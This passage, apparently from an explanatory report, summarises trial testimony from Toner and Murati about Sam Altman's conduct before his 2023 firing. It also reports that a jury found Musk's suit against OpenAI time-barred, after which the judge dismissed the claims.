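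The testimony about the firing was mostly about Altman's conduct. Toner said by video that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", according to Click2Houston (2026). Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. Her testimony matters because in 2023 she had said nothing in public to support the board. Musk's lawyer used such statements when he cross-examined Altman, and asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*.

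No video by Dafei about the trial's outcome has turned up. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) described two weeks of testimony as a battle over character. But Taha's *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 18 May the jury found Musk had waited too long to sue. The nine jurors needed less than two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, so the court never had to decide whether Altman had been honest with his board.
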